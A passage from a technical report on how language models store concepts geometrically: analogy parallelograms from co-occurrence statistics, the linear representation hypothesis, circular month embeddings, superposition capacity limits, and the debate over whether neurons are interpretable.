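Link 2 of the geometry argument is the claim that training stores information as directions and distances. The earliest evidence came from word embeddings, which give each word a single vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that in the input layer of a language model, each relation between words had a characteristic offset between their vectors. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is very close to the vector for "queen". Nobody had labelled any word as male or royal. How often words occur near each other explains most of this pattern.

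### Why analogies form parallelograms

Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j occur within a few words of each other. The ratio M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) compares this with chance, so a value of 1 means that the two words occur together as often as they would in shuffled text. The logarithm of M is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). Word2vec and GloVe, two standard methods for making word embeddings, learn only from co-occurrence counts. In effect, they factorise the table of PMI values by finding vectors whose dot products approximate its entries.

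Suppose a small part of the table of M looks like this:

| | he | she | crown |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| queen | 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| man | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| woman | 1/2 | 2 | 1/3 |

"He" is four times as likely near "king" as near "queen", and four times as likely near "man" as near "woman". Two coordinates per word are enough to reproduce the logarithms of all twelve entries. If "he" is (1, 0), "she" is (−1, 0) and "crown" is (0, 1), then "king" must be (log 2, log 3), because its dot products with those three context words must be log 2, −log 2 and log 3. By the same reasoning, "queen" is (−log 2, log 3), "man" is (log 2, −log 3) and "woman" is (−log 2, −log 3).

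King minus queen is therefore (2 log 2, 0), or (log 4, 0), and man minus woman is the same. The four word vectors are the corners of a parallelogram, so king − man + woman equals queen exactly. The logarithm is essential because it turns the equal ratios in the table into equal differences between vectors.

The condition is that p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) equals p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman) for every word χ in the vocabulary. Real text satisfies this only roughly. *Analogies Explained* (2019) proves that embeddings which factorise PMI have linear analogies, and gives explicit terms for the error.

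*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why the ratios should match. In the paper's model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine, royal or plural, and each attribute multiplies the word's co-occurrence ratios independently of the others. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute, so every analogy holds exactly, however strongly each attribute influences the text. A model with d attributes needs at most d + 1 dimensions.

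The same model predicts that factorising M without the logarithm should work less well. The raw table contains extra patterns that correspond to products of attributes, and these distort the parallelograms as the embedding gains dimensions. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Embeddings built from the logarithm did better and stayed accurate at high dimension. The model also explains an odd earlier finding, that analogies survive when researchers delete the relevant word pairs from the corpus. "King" and "queen" need never appear together, because "he", "she" and many other words still carry information about gender.

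No tidy list of attributes fully covers the meaning of a real word. "Queen" occurs near "bee" and "chess" more often than "woman" does, and such differences distort the parallelogram. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe's reported accuracy was 75% on one set of analogies but below 30% on a larger and more varied set. They also cite work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear structure for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. This is what one would expect if the geometry comes from co-occurrence, and it means that a model may lack directions for facts that its training text seldom mentions.

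### A definition for language models

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent concepts as directions among the context vectors λ(x) or the output vectors γ(y). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers had used "linear" in at least three senses. It could mean that pairs of words share an offset, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept and nothing else.

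Their definition starts from pairs of words that differ in only one concept. Gender has a linear representation if γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector, γ_W, so their lengths may vary.

The other two senses then follow from the softmax rule. The log-odds between the two words of any pair, λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), are a positive number times λ(x)·γ_W, so the single direction γ_W measures the concept for every pair. Intervention uses a vector λ_W whose dot product is positive with γ_W and zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Adding λ_W to the context vector raises the odds of "queen" over "king" but leaves the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged, because capitalisation is one of those independent concepts.

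Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model. For each word pair, they calculated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the held-out pair pointed the same way. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs aligned much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Their interventions also changed the model's predictions as intended. For example, after "Long live the", adding enough of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

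Next-token training does not determine the angles between vectors. In the toy model from the start of the report, λ(x) is (2, 1), "Paris" is (1, 1) and "Rome" is (1, 0). If we double the first coordinate of every output vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector, "Paris" becomes (2, 1), "Rome" becomes (2, 0) and the context becomes (1, 1). The scores are still 3 and 2, so every probability and the loss stay the same, but the angle between "Paris" and "Rome" shrinks from 45 degrees to about 27. Any such change keeps parallel offsets parallel but generally alters angles and lengths.

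Park and colleagues therefore propose measuring angles with a "causal inner product", a rule chosen so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They estimate it from the covariance of the output vectors, and under it most of their 27 concepts are close to perpendicular. This is weak evidence because, as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues, the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about random vectors in high dimensions. The parallel offsets are much better evidence, since unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions would almost never line up by accident.

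The theorems rely on the softmax rule, so they cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress. Claims about directions in the middle layers need separate evidence.

### Why training might produce directions

Softmax makes directions useful at the output but does not guarantee that training finds the same direction from "king" to "queen" as from "man" to "woman". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a model with yes-or-no concepts. A context settles only some of the concepts, while the next token settles all of them. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty, and the next token then settles gender.

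Jiang and colleagues' first theorem uses contexts that leave open whether the next word is male or female. If a trained model gives the same odds of male to female in all of these contexts, for every pair of words, then the offsets of all pairs have the same dot product with every such context vector. Offsets can then differ only in directions perpendicular to all of those context vectors. The premise holds when concepts are independent, but they acknowledge that it is too strict for language. For example, the odds differ between a sentence about a nurse and one about a general.

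Their second argument does not depend on this premise. Some contexts rule out a word completely, as "She is the" nearly does with "king". Lowering the excluded word's score always reduces the loss further, so the vectors grow without limit during training. As they grow, gradient descent converges on the direction that separates the male contexts from the female ones by the widest margin. The same contexts have to be separated for every word pair, so every pair ends up with the same direction.

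Jiang and colleagues prove this only for a simplified piece of the training problem, with one concept, two contexts and an exponential loss. The proof also requires that the context vectors either stay fixed or start out perpendicular and equal in length to the word offsets. In simulations of the fuller problem with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between offsets was at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. In LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues compared the offsets between translated sentences with the offsets between translated words. Offsets for matching languages aligned better than those for unrelated concepts, but far less closely than in the simulations.

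Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, start from the training text rather than from predefined concepts. They consider a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, where an entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's average, then use singular value decomposition to split the table into a sum of patterns. Each pattern gives a score to every word and every context, and its singular value measures how much of the table it accounts for. Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that training drives the word and context vectors toward these patterns, although the model never builds the table.

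For example, suppose the words are "dog", "trout", "rose" and "oak", and there are six contexts: one that either animal can complete, one that either plant can complete, and, for each word, one that only it can complete. The strongest pattern separates animals from plants and has a singular value of √3, or about 1.73. The patterns that separate dog from trout and rose from oak each have a singular value of 1. Under a squared-error loss and with small starting values, the time a pattern takes to emerge is inversely proportional to its singular value. The model should therefore learn to tell animals from plants in about 58% of the time it needs for the finer distinctions.

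Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer with a similar set of animals and plants, and it learned in this order. It learned the broad categories by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and most of the finer ones between epochs 40 and 200.

The analysis makes strong assumptions, however. It treats every context vector as freely adjustable, whereas a real network has to compute the vector from the words. It requires at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, but GPT-3 had about four times as many tokens in its vocabulary as dimensions. It also describes the limit of very long training, and the proof of the learning order does not cover cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

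In richer text, an individual singular direction usually has no clear meaning and doesn't match a concept a person would name. Zhao and Thrampoulidis recovered recognisable categories, such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months, by combining the signs of the top five to seven directions. In this account, a category is a region of the space, which is a looser claim than saying each concept has its own direction.

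*I Predict Therefore I Am* derives directions from probabilities. According to its theorem about hidden concepts, the context vector is approximately A·log p(c | x) + b, where log p(c | x) lists the log-probability of every combination of concepts given the text, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. If two contexts differ only in how likely one yes-or-no concept is, their vectors differ along a fixed direction. This would explain offsets, probes and steering vectors together.

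The theorem assumes that the model has learned the next-token probabilities perfectly and that the output vectors span the whole space. The second assumption is easily satisfied, but two other conditions are stricter. The context and the next token together must almost determine the concepts, and swapping one token in a reference set for another must barely change which concepts are implied. Together, these conditions require nearly all the information about the concepts to come from the context. That fits poorly with "The ruler of a kingdom is a", where the next token determines the gender.

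The evidence from real models, including Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek, is also fairly weak. For 27 concepts, the researchers compared the offsets between word pairs with the weights of linear classifiers and found that each classifier matched its own concept's offset and few others. But they trained the classifiers on the word pairs they had used to compute the offsets, so a good match was likely anyway.

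Several of these theories predict perfect alignment, which trained networks seldom reach. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how much alignment to expect and how it changes during training. Their network classifies objects by two concepts, shape and colour. They measure the cosine α between the shape offset among red objects and the shape offset among blue ones. At the end of training it is

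α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

νₓ for the inputs and ν_y for the targets measure how strong the interaction between shape and colour is relative to shape alone. An interaction is anything that depends on the combination of the two, such as a label that applies only to red squares and blue circles. If νₓ is 0.25 and ν_y is 0.16, α is about 0.67. If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, α is 1.

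The exact solution requires a two-layer linear network, squared error, a symmetric dataset and a final layer that is always at its optimum. This setup is not a model of next-token prediction, but Yang and colleagues extend parts of the theory to deeper and nonlinear networks. They predict that a nonlinear step weakens the alignment, and they found evidence of this in Google's Gemma 4. The formula also helps explain the mixed results for analogies. Concepts in language interact, as the bees and chess pieces around "queen" illustrate, so a theory should predict offsets that are only roughly parallel.

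### Why months form a circle

Many concepts have more than two values. In language models, the vectors for months form a loop and those for historical years form a curve, and linear probes can read latitude and longitude from the vectors for places. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives all of these from one property of text. For months, the property is that how often two of them occur together depends mainly on the gap between them. January and February occur together about as often as June and July, and months further apart occur together less often.

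The four seasons are enough to show how this produces a circle. Suppose that the PMI of a season with itself is 1, with a neighbouring season 0.2 and with the opposite season −0.4:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| summer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| autumn | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Embedding methods that factorise a matrix build their coordinates from its eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that multiplying by the matrix only rescales. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, or scaling factors, supply the largest coordinates.

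Multiplying the matrix by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (1.4, 0, −1.4, 0), so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.4. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is another, with the same eigenvalue. The two lists are a cosine and a sine, each sampled four times in a year. Using them as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), all multiplied by the same constant, so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

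Of the two remaining eigenvectors, one has the same value for every season and disappears when the vectors are centred on their average. The other alternates between 1 and −1, but its eigenvalue is only 0.2, so it contributes little.

Every circulant matrix has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors, because shifting a wave by one step gives a wave of the same frequency. If the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, the twelve months therefore form a circle with 30 degrees between neighbours. Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence in Wikipedia falls roughly exponentially with the time between two months, which lets them calculate the size of each ripple. If co-occurrence falls by a factor of e for every six months, the twice-yearly wave has about half the amplitude of the yearly one.

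Years do not form a cycle, so 1700 and 2000 are not neighbours. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles, and the years lie along an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can still recover the date from this curve, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves the approximation. The date is therefore linear in the sense that a probe can measure it, even though no single offset takes every year to the next. The same reasoning applies to places on a map, with waves in two dimensions.

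Karkada and colleagues compared the calculated shapes with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, larger text-embedding models and the internal vectors of large language models. The months and years closely matched the predicted curves. For the 48 contiguous American states, the predictions used only the distances between their centres, but the main patterns of variation still agreed well with the measured ones. How quickly co-occurrence falls off is a free parameter, so predicting a curve's exact proportions requires some fitting, although the circle and the order of the months do not depend on this parameter.

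In their most informative test, they removed the apparent cause of the circle by deleting every entry for two months occurring together from a Wikipedia table with 25,000 words. This affected at most 144 of the table's 625 million entries. When they then built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the correct order. They left out "May" because it is also a verb. The circle remained because thousands of other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so these words are enough to place the months in relation to each other. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months recovered the circle, but adding number words such as "one" and "seventeen" did not.

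So the geometry reflects a hidden variable, the time of year, that influences many words at once. It does not record which months appear side by side. This account is close to link 1, because an ideal predictor also infers a hidden variable from its effects on the text.

The theory covers only static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. A language model adjusts each word's vector to its context, and Karkada and colleagues observed that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer. Pairwise counts cannot explain that improvement. The theory also leaves out hierarchies, such as the relation between "mammal" and "animal".

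### When every context occurs only once

Counting arguments are hard to apply to long texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token contexts, while a training corpus contains only trillions of tokens. Short contexts such as "the colour" recur with many continuations, but nearly every long context occurs only once, so the data contain exactly one next token for it.

This removes the information that Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory depends on. In that theory, two contexts are similar because the same words can follow them. In the 2025 doctoral thesis *The implicit geometry of language*, Zhao proves that contexts with identical sets of next tokens converge to a single direction. If each context has only one next token, any two sets are either identical or share no tokens. Training is then predicted to end in neural collapse, where contexts with the same next token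 form a group and all groups are equally far apart if they are equally common. A context about something red would then be as far from one about something blue as from one about a circle.

*Beyond Co-occurence* (2026) examines this in a controlled setting where the inputs share hidden attributes but each input has its own label. Inputs with shared attributes clustered early in training, even though the labels don't reward grouping them. With enough capacity and time, the clusters dissolved and the network reached the equal spacing that neural collapse predicts.

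The early clusters probably form because a network has to compute its context vectors from shared parameters. Two sentences that both contain "red" use the same embedding for it, so an update made for one sentence also changes the other's context vector. Zhao and Thrampoulidis remove this effect by letting every context vector vary freely. A network with shared parameters needs time and spare capacity to treat each input as a separate case. This explanation is consistent with work cited by Karkada and colleagues, which finds that language models learn simple statistics, such as which pairs of words occur together, before more complicated ones.

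If the same holds at scale, large models arrange their inputs by meaning during training but would lose that arrangement if they reached the lowest possible loss on the training text. They see most of their text only a few times, so they may stop well short of the collapsed state. The controlled experiment is too small to settle whether they do. It does rule out the simple argument that a network must arrange its inputs by meaning to minimise the training loss, because this network eventually minimised the loss by discarding that arrangement.

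### Curves, and what counts as the same geometry

The circles formed by days and months are counterexamples to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a network represents all its features as directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from a weak version, in which a network represents some of its features that way. The spirals that researchers have found for numbers in several models, and for chemical elements in a version of LLaMA 3, are also counterexamples to the strong version. In one kind of recurrent network, a token's position determines the size of its vector, so different positions form concentric layers.

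The weak version has the opposite problem, because hardly any finding could refute it. A positive result for one concept in one model implies nothing about other concepts or models. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a testable claim must specify the model, layer, feature and dataset.

Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how researchers define the feature. When they probed the Othello transformer, OthelloGPT, for whether each piece was black or white, linear probes reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when they probed for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. The network encoded the information linearly, but relative to whose turn it was. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher defined the feature differently from how the network represents it.

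Yao, Li and Liu (2026) go further in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, arguing that there is no single hypothesis to test. Their argument depends on when two sets of vectors count as the same representation, since one can rescale or rotate the coordinates without changing what the model does. The doubling and halving of coordinates in the earlier example was such a change.

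An offset and a probe can both be the vector (1, 1) in one coordinate system. If the first coordinate of every representation doubles, the offset becomes (2, 1), but the probe must become (1/2, 1) to give the same readings as before. The two vectors matched only because of the original choice of coordinates, so evidence for a claim about one is not automatically evidence for a claim about the other.

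Yao and colleagues classify common measurements by which changes to the vectors leave them the same. Any invertible linear change preserves the number of dimensions a set of vectors occupies. Of these changes, only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, and even uniform rescaling alters distances. Some parts of a transformer allow any invertible linear change without affecting the output. In attention, for example, one can stretch the query vectors and compensate in the key vectors they are matched against. An angle between two vectors there depends on how the parameters are written down, so an equivalent copy of the model could have a different angle.

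Their argument also makes curves easier to reconcile with linear structure. A circle lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional linear space. Stretching the coordinates turns the circle into an ellipse but keeps the months in order around the loop. The circle refutes the claim that every concept has one direction, but a model's vectors could still be sums of separate parts, some of which need more than one dimension.

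A more modest form of link 2 survives these objections. Regularities in text do become geometric regularities, for reasons theorists can partly derive. The best-supported ones are parallel offsets, the order of points along a curve and the subspace a concept occupies. Exact angles and distances have much less support. The evidence is strongest for common words and for simple attributes such as gender, tense, date and place. None of the derivations covers a concept like "this step follows from the previous one".

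### From a map to an inference

In the 2013 analogy, the researchers did the reasoning by choosing which vectors to add and subtract, then searching the vocabulary for the word nearest to the result. The embedding made the calculation easy, but it contained no procedure for carrying it out or for recognising when a question required it.

Co-occurrence also lacks the direction from premise to conclusion that inference needs. The table of M is symmetric, since "king" occurs near "crown" exactly as often as "crown" occurs near "king". For the same reason, the circle of months would be identical if the calendar ran backwards. To find the month five after November, a model needs to move 150 degrees round the circle, and it needs to have learned from word order or worked examples which way to go.

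## How much a high-dimensional space can hold

A model can represent gender with a single direction and the months with a plane, but a model of general text must also represent an enormous number of other concepts. Link 3 of the geometry argument is that a high-dimensional space has room for them. A short proof supports this for storing the concepts, but reading them back and computing with them are much more demanding.

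### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space of d dimensions has far more than d nearly perpendicular directions, which can be shown with random vectors. A vector whose coordinates are each set to 1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip has length 1. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is the average of d random signs, so it is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with several billion parameters, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a typical pair is within about one degree of a right angle.

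Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the standard argument that turns this into a count. The chance that one pair's cosine exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m vectors, and by the union bound, the chance that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the chances for each pair. That sum is less than m² exp(−dε²/2), which is at most 1 when m ≤ exp(dε²/4). The chance of failure is then below 1, so some set of m vectors must have every pairwise cosine between −ε and ε.

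For 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about 28,000 vectors at ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at ε = 0.2. Tripling the dimensions to 12,288, the width of GPT-3, cubes both numbers, so 28,000 becomes about 2 × 10¹³.

### Reading concepts back

Suppose a representation is the sum of the directions of all the concepts active in a text. Its dot product with one concept's direction gives that concept's strength plus interference, which is a small contribution from every other active concept in proportion to the cosine between their directions. If the 28,000 vectors have cosines below 0.1 and at most five concepts are active, each with strength 1, the interference stays below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 then always separates active concepts from inactive ones.

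With ten active concepts, the same guarantee needs cosines below 0.05. The formula then gives only 13 vectors, far fewer than the 4,096 that can be exactly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues prove that this sharp loss of capacity is largely unavoidable. A width proportional to k² log m is enough to read any k active concepts out of m with dot products, and no arrangement works with a width much below (k²/log k) log(m/k). Because the required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of concepts, that total can be exponentially large, but the number active at once has to be small.

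These guarantees cover the worst case, in which all the interference shifts a reading in the same direction. Random overlaps mostly cancel, so fifty other active concepts in 4,096 dimensions would typically shift a reading by only √50/64, or about 0.11.

A more elaborate decoder can search for the smallest set of strengths that reproduces the whole vector. This requires a width of only about k log(m/k), according to a classical result in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. But a feed-forward step starts by taking dot products and cannot run such a search, so the stricter bound applies to what the next layer can use immediately.

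### Superposition in small networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training makes use of this room. Its networks receive a list of features, each zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each network compresses the list into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct it. To reconstruct a feature, the network takes the dot product of the compressed list with that feature's direction, adds a learned constant and replaces any negative result with zero (ReLU).

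When five features are always active and the network has only two dimensions, it gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When the features are rarely active, it represents all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products equal the cosines between the directions, which are 1 for the feature itself, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding −0.31 to each dot product and applying the ReLU sets the four false readings to 0, but also lowers the true one to 0.69.

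This fails when two features that are not neighbours are active together. Each pushes the other's reading below zero, while the inactive feature between them gets a reading of 0.31, so the output misses both active features and includes an inactive one. If each feature is active 1% of the time, an active feature coincides with another only about 4% of the time, so storing all five is worth the occasional error. If each is active half the time, this rises to 94%.

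The ReLU is essential, because a purely linear version of the network never stores more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features stored in one dimension, as a single number. One feature raises the number and the other lowers it, and a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare enough. In this example, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Garg and colleagues find that a ReLU adds little to capacity, but their bound must hold for every combination of active features. Shi and colleagues instead average over combinations, and those that the decoder recovers poorly are rare.

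Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear which of their results would apply to real networks. Much of the later evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which can list many more features than a layer has dimensions. The length of such a list is a poor measure of the layer's capacity, because Shi and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several tests even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

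The directions in real models are also far from random. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) constructed 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in two of Meta's Llama models. Three dimensions accounted for over 45% of the variation among the axes in the 3-billion-parameter model and over 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with about 9% if all the axes were perpendicular. Moving the representation of "piano" toward "beautiful" also makes the model more likely to describe a piano as soft, and such side effects were larger when the cosine between the two axes was larger. The overlap here matches associations that people also have, although the capacity calculation treats overlap as noise. A model that learns something about beautiful things could therefore apply part of it to soft things, which perpendicular directions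 would not allow.

### Computing takes more room than storing

A reasoning step has to produce new concepts from stored ones, such as "carry the 1" from two digits. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of logical tasks, a network with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. This limit exists because each new feature uses some of the network's parameters, and n neurons reading from n others have only n² connections. For 4,096 neurons, the limit is about two million features, ignoring constant factors. That is hundreds of features per neuron, but far fewer than the 6 × 10¹⁷ directions available for storage.

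Reasoning also takes many steps, and interference can accumulate across them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed layers that correct the resulting errors. These layers let a network of width d emulate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5 over many steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width 4,096 would be enough for a circuit about 262,000 wide.

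These networks are mathematical constructions, and training may not find them. One small trained network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

### The dispute over neurons

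A neuron in a language model is a single unit of a feed-forward step. It computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, and superposition became the leading explanation.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, and estimates that about 90% of the halves in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job. Halves that appear to mix several concepts often turn out to be extensions of a single one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says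 that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from work at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by examining what neurons write into the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password cracking and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

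In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues report that neurons are also sparsely active. They tested a model that sends each token through a few specialised blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. However, they found that some neurons had several unrelated functions.

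The research group inneratom-ai (2026) extended the sparsity test to 23 open models in a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the largest model that is about 4,600 per layer, while its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. If each of those neurons wrote a separate concept, the worst-case guarantee would not apply, because it would need a width on the order of 4,600², or about 21 million. But many of the neurons probably adjust the same concepts.

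The dispute has limited bearing on storage, because neither mixed nor clean neurons settle whether a model uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can look mixed even when all the concept directions are perpendicular, because those directions do not line up with individual neurons. Clean neurons, in turn, can still share dimensions when they write to the residual stream. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons across its layers, all writing into the same 12,288 dimensions. At most 12,288 of their output vectors can be mutually perpendicular, so the outputs have to share dimensions unless many neurons write the same thing or later layers erase what earlier ones wrote.

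Linsefors (2026) takes roughly this position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons ("MLP" is another name for the feed-forward step). Linsefors argues, in part, that superposition in both places would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, the number of neurons is a better estimate of how many concepts a model computes than the n²/log n limit. The number of facts could still exceed the number of neurons, because a combination of neurons can represent a fact. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

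### Dimensions in use during training

A model doesn't have to use all of its dimensions equally. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (NeurIPS 2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured how many dimensions were in effective use as training proceeded. They collected final-layer vectors for 15,000 passages and calculated the share of total variance, pᵢ, along each principal direction. The effective dimension is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). It is 3 if three directions have equal shares, and about 1.5 if the shares are 90%, 5% and 5%.

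In two families of open models, OLMo and Pythia, the loss fell fairly steadily during training, while the effective dimension collapsed at the very start, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank. In one OLMo model, more growth and shrinkage followed.

To measure memorisation, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's probabilities with those of a simple lookup program. The program finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that also occurs in the training corpus and predicts whatever followed it there. The match between Pythia and the program improved while the effective dimension grew, peaked near the end of that growth, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Pythia's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose both while the dimension grew and while it shrank, but its accuracy on open trivia questions rose suddenly, mostly during the shrinkage.

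Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational, so the findings do not establish that models memorise as they expand and generalise as they contract. Trivia questions mainly test recall of facts. The team also reproduced the three phases in a small linear model that does no reasoning. In that model, the phases required only that some tokens be much more common than others and that there be fewer dimensions than tokens. Common tokens separate first and spread out, and the rarer ones then have to reuse the directions that are already dominant.

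Directions with little variance can also matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in a Pythia model, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about what guessing among four options would give. Removing the strongest directions had little effect. A model with a low effective dimension may therefore still use the rest of the space.

### Room for a rule and room for a table

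The capacity theorems hold whatever the concepts are. Garg and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, so "the text is a question" and "the text is on this randomly chosen list" both qualify.

Suppose a model gives each of 28,000 sums its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others, and attaches the correct answer to each one. Shuffling the answers would leave the number of directions, their cosines and the interference between them unchanged. Only the correct answers follow a rule that extends to other sums, but nothing about the space distinguishes them from the shuffled ones.

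Real networks can learn arbitrary tables too. Standard image classifiers can fit a training set perfectly after researchers replace every label with a random one, although they then do no better than chance on new images. The same architecture with the same number of dimensions generalises well when the labels are correct, so its capacity cannot explain the difference.

A shortage of room does not explain why a model would learn a rule for addition instead of memorising sums. A complete table of four-digit sums has 81 million entries of about 14 bits each, or roughly 140 megabytes, while the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model usually take up 16 gigabytes. A complete table of twelve-digit sums would have about 8 × 10²³ entries, too many for any model, but a model could still memorise the comparatively few that occur in its training text. Those memorised sums would not help when new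 text contained a different one, so the rule would give a lower loss on new text. This advantage comes from the variety of the text, and adding dimensions does not increase it.

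## How memorised facts form a map that supports inference

Unlike sums, many facts do not follow a rule. Nothing about the names "Chad" and "Niger" reveals that the two countries share a border, so a model has to memorise each border separately. But networks that memorise only which items are neighbours sometimes also learn roughly how far apart all the other items are. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that knowing these distances can turn a reasoning problem of up to ten steps into a single comparison.

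### A lookup table and a map

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs. Suppose a network is given a node u and must predict a neighbour v. It can store the edges in two quite different ways.

In associative memory, each node has an arbitrary embedding Φ(u), nearly perpendicular to all the others, and a separate matrix W stores the facts. The score for v after u is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). In the simplest case, each embedding has a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and W has a 1 for every edge and a 0 for every other pair.

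In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves hold the facts, and the score is just the dot product Φ(u)·Φ(v). Nodes that are close in the graph have large dot products, even if they never occur together in training.

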